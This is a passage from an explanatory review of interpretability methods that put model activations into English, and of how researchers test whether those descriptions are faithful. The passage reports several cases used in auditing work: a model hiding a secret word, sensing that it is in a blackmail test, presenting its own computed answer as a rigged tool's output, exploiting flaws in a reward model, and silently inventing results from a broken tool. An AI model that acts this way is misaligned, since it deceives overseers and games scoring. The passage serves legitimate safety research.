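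This is good evidence that the description reflects something the model uses, but the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions at a single token of the system prompt and added the resulting difference to the activation at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind, although the edit mentioned no particular number. The tendency to give even numbers depended on small details of the prompt and apparently did not occur in the public version of the model.

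Free-text descriptions are most useful when researchers don't know what to ask. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model were treating the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers then suspected, and found, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. With an oracle, they would have had to think to ask about Russian, and the question itself might have prompted the answer. When they trained their own oracles, rewording a question could shift the scores by 10 per cent.

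The method takes a lot of compute to run because the verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes. In practice, this limits researchers to about ten thousand tokens of a conversation. Training also takes a lot of compute, and each autoencoder covers only one layer.

### Putting a difference into words

Since activations are vectors, we can subtract one from another and have the verbalizer describe the difference. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, first checked that the verbalizer handles such arithmetic sensibly, using analogies such as word2vec's "king" minus "man" plus "woman". In four open models, 80 to 87 per cent of the descriptions named the right word, and they almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

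Describing "woman" alone served as a control for shortcuts. When none of those descriptions mentioned "queen", the combined vector still produced "queen" 77 to 82 per cent of the time. This result fits the linear representation hypothesis, at least for pairs of words with a regular relation, but the experiment doesn't test grammar.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues then compared models before and after fine-tuning. If a token's activation is [3, 1] in the original model and [3, 5] in the fine-tuned one, the difference is [0, 4], which contains only what fine-tuning changed. They tested 20 versions of each model, each trained to hide a secret word. Descriptions of the differences revealed the word for most versions, often at tokens before the user's message, so researchers could find it without having the model write anything.

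The difference between two models' activations looks unlike the activations the verbalizer learned from, because it lacks everything the two models share. Further training on differences helped Qwen2.5 7B much more than Gemma 3 12B. For secret words held out of that training, the share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B and from 5.9 to 10.0 per cent for Gemma 3 12B.

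The method was weaker when the change was a general tendency instead of a word. Three models had learned to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. An automated auditor scored an average of 2.67 out of 5 with the autoencoder's descriptions, 3.18 with an activation oracle, and 3.55 with a method that combines steering with simpler readings of the differences. The descriptions tended to open with remarks about genre and format, a pattern left over from training, and mentioned the advice only in passing.

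### From language models to pictures

An image generator's activations are further removed from English than a language model's. A diffusion model generates a picture by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained an activation oracle to answer questions about the final picture using activations from partway through this process.

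The image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, divides a picture into patches and has an activation for each. A small network condenses these activations into 64 vectors of the right length, which go into the placeholders of a language model. The researchers trained the oracle on about 2.5 million questions and answers. These covered both what the image prompt specified and details it left to the generator, such as the colour of a letter when the prompt said only "capital letter a".

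After 6 of 28 steps, the oracle answered such questions better than a model given the picture at that step. The oracle's accuracy was low when the researchers shuffled the activations between questions, so its answers depended on the activations and not only on what pictures usually contain. It could read layout and lighting early, while colours and textures became clearer later.

The researchers also used the oracle in reverse, adjusting the generator until the oracle gave a chosen answer about its activations. When they allowed only small changes to the picture, this produced the desired attribute 41 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for an existing method. With larger changes, the rates were closer, at 81 and 76 per cent.

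### How far one reader can go

Training a new autoencoder for every model would be expensive, but autoencoders often still work on lightly fine-tuned versions of the same model, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observed informally and Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured. For the versions of Qwen2.5 7B with secret words, the original autoencoder's FVE was slightly higher than for the original model. For Llama 3.3 70B, it fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts about the secret. The autoencoder became unusable on a version of Qwen2.5 trained further on 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code.

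Sharing a reader between separately trained models is harder because their coordinates may not match. But Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Costarelli and colleagues (2024) and Li and colleagues (2025) in which trained readers could interpret activations from a different model. Li and colleagues also found that models explained their own computations better than another model could.

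## How the English is checked against the activations

Like Christiano and colleagues' human simulator, a verbalizer may recover the input text from an activation and then write what a language model would plausibly be thinking at that point. To test whether it does more, researchers need cases where the input text alone would lead to the wrong answer or no answer.

### Questions that need no activations

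*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) defines privileged information as information about a model that we can get by inspecting its internal states but not by prompting it. The paper tests two verbalizers. Patchscopes needs no training and inserts the activation for a single token into another prompt. LIT, a model fine-tuned on the LatentQA task, reads the activations for every token of the input.

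Earlier work had tested such verbalizers on simple facts, such as which currency a country uses. As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave the same language model the input text and the question but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline and LIT both averaged 64 per cent over six kinds of facts, and Patchscopes averaged 38. With Ministral 8B, the baseline scored 68 per cent, LIT 61 and Patchscopes 27. A good score on this test is therefore no evidence that a verbalizer has extracted anything from the activations beyond the input text.

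The activations contain enough of the input text for another model to answer many of the questions from it. Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations at layer 15, then had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the reconstruction. Llama got 82 per cent of the currencies right, compared with 79 per cent for LIT. For athletes' sports, it got 76 per cent right, compared with LIT's 84 per cent.

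For a stricter test, the researchers needed facts that the target model knew and the verbalizer didn't. They fine-tuned Llama on biographies of invented people, gave it questions about these people, and had the verbalizer answer from the activations. In one version, the facts fitted the person's name, so that someone with an Italian name would tend to come from Italy. In another, the researchers shuffled the facts between people, and in a third they made up the countries, foods and games as well. For the country of origin, the results were:

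| Facts the target model had learned | LIT | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Typical for the name | 72% | 36% |
| Shuffled between people | 3% | 2% |
| Made up | 0% | 0% |

If LIT was reading the country from the activations, shuffling should have made little difference. When the verbalizers read activations from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, their answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones.

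The researchers also tried the reverse, with a verbalizer that had learned the made-up facts and a target model that hadn't. LIT's answers still matched the made-up facts in 12 to 45 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of fact, although the target model could not have supplied them. Some of these answers may be guesses, since each kind of fact had at most ten possible values.

Other verbalizers have done better. Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracles recovered some facts about invented people they hadn't been trained on, and some secret words that weren't in the prompt. So a verbalizer can report facts it doesn't know itself, though not yet reliably. Li and colleagues don't rule this out. They studied only models with about 8 billion parameters, and they mainly call for tests that control where an answer comes from.

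Fraser-Taliente and colleagues grant a similar point about natural language autoencoders. During training, the autoencoders' descriptions got better at conveying information that the activation should contain, but some gains were small. On a classification task, for example, Claude Opus 4.6's autoencoder improved from 83 to 86 per cent. They add that a model with access to the full input would probably do well on all of these tests.

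The same objection applies to the reconstruction score. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description. It explained 64 per cent of the variance in the activations. An autoencoder that read 12 consecutive activations reached about 80 per cent, and its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text. A verbalizer can therefore get much of its score by repeating the input.

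### True themes and false details

We can check some statements in a description by reading the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary texts, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims and judge them. A substantial share were confabulations, false statements that the verbalizer presents as content of the activation. The rate stayed roughly flat throughout training.

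Most of the false claims were related to the text. For example, the description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names, which were right more often than supposed quotations or other specific details.

Claims that recurred across tokens were also more often true. The researchers generated a description at each of the last ten tokens of a text and, for each claim in the final description, counted how many of the earlier ones also contained it. But neighbouring activations have nearly the same context, so a mistake that comes from the verbalizer's own associations could recur too.

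The reconstructor provides another check. Deleting a claim should make the reconstruction worse if the claim describes something in the activation, and should matter less if the claim is invented. On average, deleting true claims did worsen the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Deleting false claims worsened it more when they were related to the text than when they were not, perhaps because a claim that names the wrong Korean chronicle still gives the reconstructor a lot of information about the subject. The results for individual texts were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

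Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce confabulation directly. After normal training, they trained their autoencoder for another 50 rounds, in which Claude Opus 4.8 rewarded accurate claims and penalised false ones. The autoencoder's checkable claims became substantially more accurate, and the only clear loss was that it mentioned artificially injected concepts less often.

When the researchers penalised false claims throughout training, the descriptions became vague. One text announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The standard description placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago, while the one trained with the penalty mentioned only an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation". The reward also excluded claims about the model's inner state, because the judge could not check them, so we cannot tell from the drop in errors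 about the text whether those claims became more accurate.

Training an autoencoder only to reconstruct activations may do little to make its descriptions true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who started one autoencoder on ordinary descriptions and another on implausible ones. After training, the first explained 70 per cent of the variance and the second 68 per cent. But a judge model rated 7.6 per cent of the first autoencoder's claims as plausible, and only 0.7 per cent of the second's. The reconstruction scores do not reflect this tenfold difference. Even 7.6 per cent is very low, so the judge was probably strict.

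### Rewording the description

An implausible description that still allows a good reconstruction suggests that the verbalizer and reconstructor share a private code. If the code lies in the choice or order of words, rewording or reordering the description should destroy it. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the fraction of variance explained only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Summarising a description in two or three sentences lowered it much more, as did removing contradictory claims, but both also remove information.

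Denamganaï ran a similar test on a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Another model reworded the descriptions without changing their meaning, and Denamganaï measured how far the reconstruction moved, as a share of the distance to the reconstruction for a different conversation. The median shift was 2.1 per cent. Shuffling the words moved the reconstruction 15.2 per cent, which Denamganaï attributes to a convention about word order, though shuffling ordinary English also destroys much of its meaning. In 5 per cent of cases, rewording moved the reconstruction more than 25 per cent even though a judge model rated the meaning as unchanged.

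These results are good evidence against a code hidden in the wording, but they do not exclude one in the content. If a verbalizer always wrote "teapot" for France, translating its output into French would change the word to "théière", and a reconstructor that can process French could still decode it. To catch such a code, we have to compare the verbalizer's claims with the text.

### Trademark or copyright

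An auditor usually wants to know whether one particular claim is true. Denamganaï tested whether a description that identifies its activation also helps with this. The test scores a candidate description c for an activation h by how closely the reconstruction aligns with the activation:

score(c, h) = cos(AR(c), h)

For each of 40 conversations, Denamganaï compared the verbalizer's description with eight descriptions of activations from other conversations. The verbalizer's description won all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then replaced the other descriptions with copies of the original in which one claim was changed, for example from trademark law to copyright law. Over 35 conversations, the original won only 60.2 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 47.1 to 72.8), which is compatible with guessing.

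This is because the reconstruction already misses the real activation by about 22 degrees, and changing one word moves it by 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to that error. Similarly, someone who stands 22 metres from a flag and steps 1.6 metres sideways ends up √(22² + 1.6²), or about 22.06 metres, from it. A false claim increased the error by only 0.06 degrees on average. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, so new wording affected the error more than a false statement did. The same geometry probably also explains why the deletion test works poorly for individual claims.

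The experiment assumes that the verbalizer's original description is true. Since confabulation is common, some edits must have replaced one false claim with another, which would pull the result towards 50 per cent. The sample is also small and comes from one autoencoder. But the reconstructor had an advantage over any human auditor, because the score compares each candidate with the real activation.

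### A belief nobody can observe

Auditors especially want to know whether a model suspects it is being tested, because it might then behave better than it would in normal use. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that an engineer is going to replace it and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined to do so and didn't mention a test, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

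Nobody can directly observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three changes that should affect this belief and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly. They described 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware of a test if any description indicated one. A grader model judged the descriptions and agreed with two of the researchers on 97 per cent of 186 descriptions.

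They began by comparing 16 evaluations with real use. In ten of the evaluations, more than 5 per cent of responses counted as aware of being tested, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. In real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, 2 of 50 responses counted as aware. Both came from conversations about designing evaluations, so the method had apparently counted discussion of testing as suspicion of being tested.

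A rate of 4 per cent is low for a rule that gives each response 50 chances of a false alarm. If every description had an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the rule would flag 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent, of responses. The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, it flagged fewer responses than could be flagged from the model's own words, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. Even descriptions of tokens next to an explicit mention of the test often did not reflect it.

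Next, the researchers steered the model with a vector they had computed by comparing a prompt that said the model was being tested with a matched prompt that didn't. Adding the vector increased measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it decreased awareness. For the third change, they made the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic, for example by rewriting a chemistry exam question as a request from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same every time, but several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

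Two of these changes alter the text, so they don't resolve the doubt we started with. A verbalizer that recovered an exam question from the activation could infer on its own that this was probably a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that a single activation gives the verbalizer less material for such inferences than the whole conversation would. Steering is stronger evidence because it acts on the activations directly. But the vector comes from prompts that mention testing, so it may represent the topic of testing as well as the belief that the model is being tested. The researchers claim only that the measure rises and falls with the belief, so a score of 20 per cent doesn't mean that the model is 20 per cent sure it is in a test.

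Denamganaï proposes a cleaner experiment, in which researchers steer a model while it reads an unchanged transcript. This gives two internal states for one text, so anyone who sees only the text has to guess which state the model is in. A verbalizer that can tell the states apart must be reading the activations.

### An oracle that misses its own secret

A verbalizer can also leave out something that it could have reported. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They trained one activation oracle on activations from the original Qwen and others on activations from the copies with secrets. One might expect an oracle trained on the "leaf" model to be best at finding "leaf". It was the worst:

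| Oracle trained on activations from | Named the secret word |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A model with a different secret | 71% |
| A model with the same secret | 35% |

These figures are for models trained only on the hinting game. For models that had learned to refuse direct questions about the secret, all the oracles did worse and the differences were smaller.

The blind spot is in the oracle, not in the model it reads. When a model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the leaf oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, while the moon oracle did the opposite. A linear probe could still detect the missing word inside the oracle. Undoing the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 partly restored its ability to name the word, which suggests the fine-tuning changed how the oracle turned the information into an answer.

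One plausible reason is that a word present in every training activation never helps distinguish between answers, so the oracle learns to ignore it. Natural language autoencoders could have a similar weakness, because anything that is the same in every activation is part of the average, and describing it doesn't increase the fraction of variance explained. This matters for audits because a hidden goal might always be present. Bersia and Gaintseva studied only five words in one model, but their results are a reason to compare a specialised oracle with one trained on the original model.

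### What Qwen could not say

Bazzani and Mossing built tests that resemble an auditor's work and have known answers. Mossing also co-wrote the original autoencoder paper, so these tests are not fully independent of it.

One set of tests looked for knowledge that Qwen3-8B has but can't report. The researchers asked Qwen for a blogger's age group, the period in which someone wrote a book, or the native language of an essay's author. They gave it either the text or descriptions of its own activations on that text, and phrased the question in 32 ways. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every phrasing. This partly answers Li and colleagues, because here the same model did worse with only the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so a better reader could have worked out from the text what Qwen could not report.

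Another test concerned whether descriptions of Qwen's activations reveal why it made a mistake. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark next to the correct option, then one with the mark next to a wrong option. The mark had misled Qwen if it chose the marked option but answered correctly without the mark, and had not if Qwen gave the same wrong answer either way. A judge read descriptions of the activation at the last mark and tried to tell which had happened. The judge's performance improved during the first 100 rounds of training, but neither more training nor the researchers' improvements to the autoencoder raised it further.

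The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues that tested several methods that use activations, including natural language autoencoders. These methods predicted the effects of changing a prompt no better than a method that used only the transcript.

In a third test, Qwen had to look something up with a broken tool, and the researchers kept the cases in which it invented the answer without saying so. Some descriptions revealed this with phrases such as "mock license records". Only about 1 per cent of descriptions indicated an invention when there was none. But the results varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use this test to compare autoencoders.

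After the first 100 rounds of training, descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a maths problem and less informative about when someone had written a book, even though reconstruction kept improving.

### Which statements have passed a test

Statements about the general subject of the input have the best support, although anyone with the input can check them without a verbalizer. Names, quotations and other details often don't match the input. Recovering words and facts that researchers have planted in a model is better evidence that a verbalizer reads the activations, because the input doesn't contain them. Success rates on these tests range from 94 per cent for some secret words to zero for some invented biographies.

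The evidence for statements about what a model is doing comes from individual cases. In one, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, as if it had come from the tool. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand, and a separate analysis of its features confirmed this. The descriptions also mentioned deception when the model gave its answer, but the feature analysis did not test that claim.

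Even when a description of a hidden motive is correct, it can be hard to tell whether it came from the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers. The model had learned about these flaws from documents describing an invented Oxford study. Auditing agents with an autoencoder could discover the motive without seeing the training data, and some descriptions named the study. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the same model, so it may have drawn on its own memory of the study, as Li and colleagues would suspect. An autoencoder for a later layer did not mention the scoring system, which suggests that the activations contributed something. The descriptions can therefore give an auditor a useful lead, but they do not show that the model was thinking of the study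 when it answered.

Nobody has yet validated, as a class, statements about a model's beliefs, plans or reasons. The tests of evaluation awareness support comparisons between groups of responses, but not conclusions about a single response.
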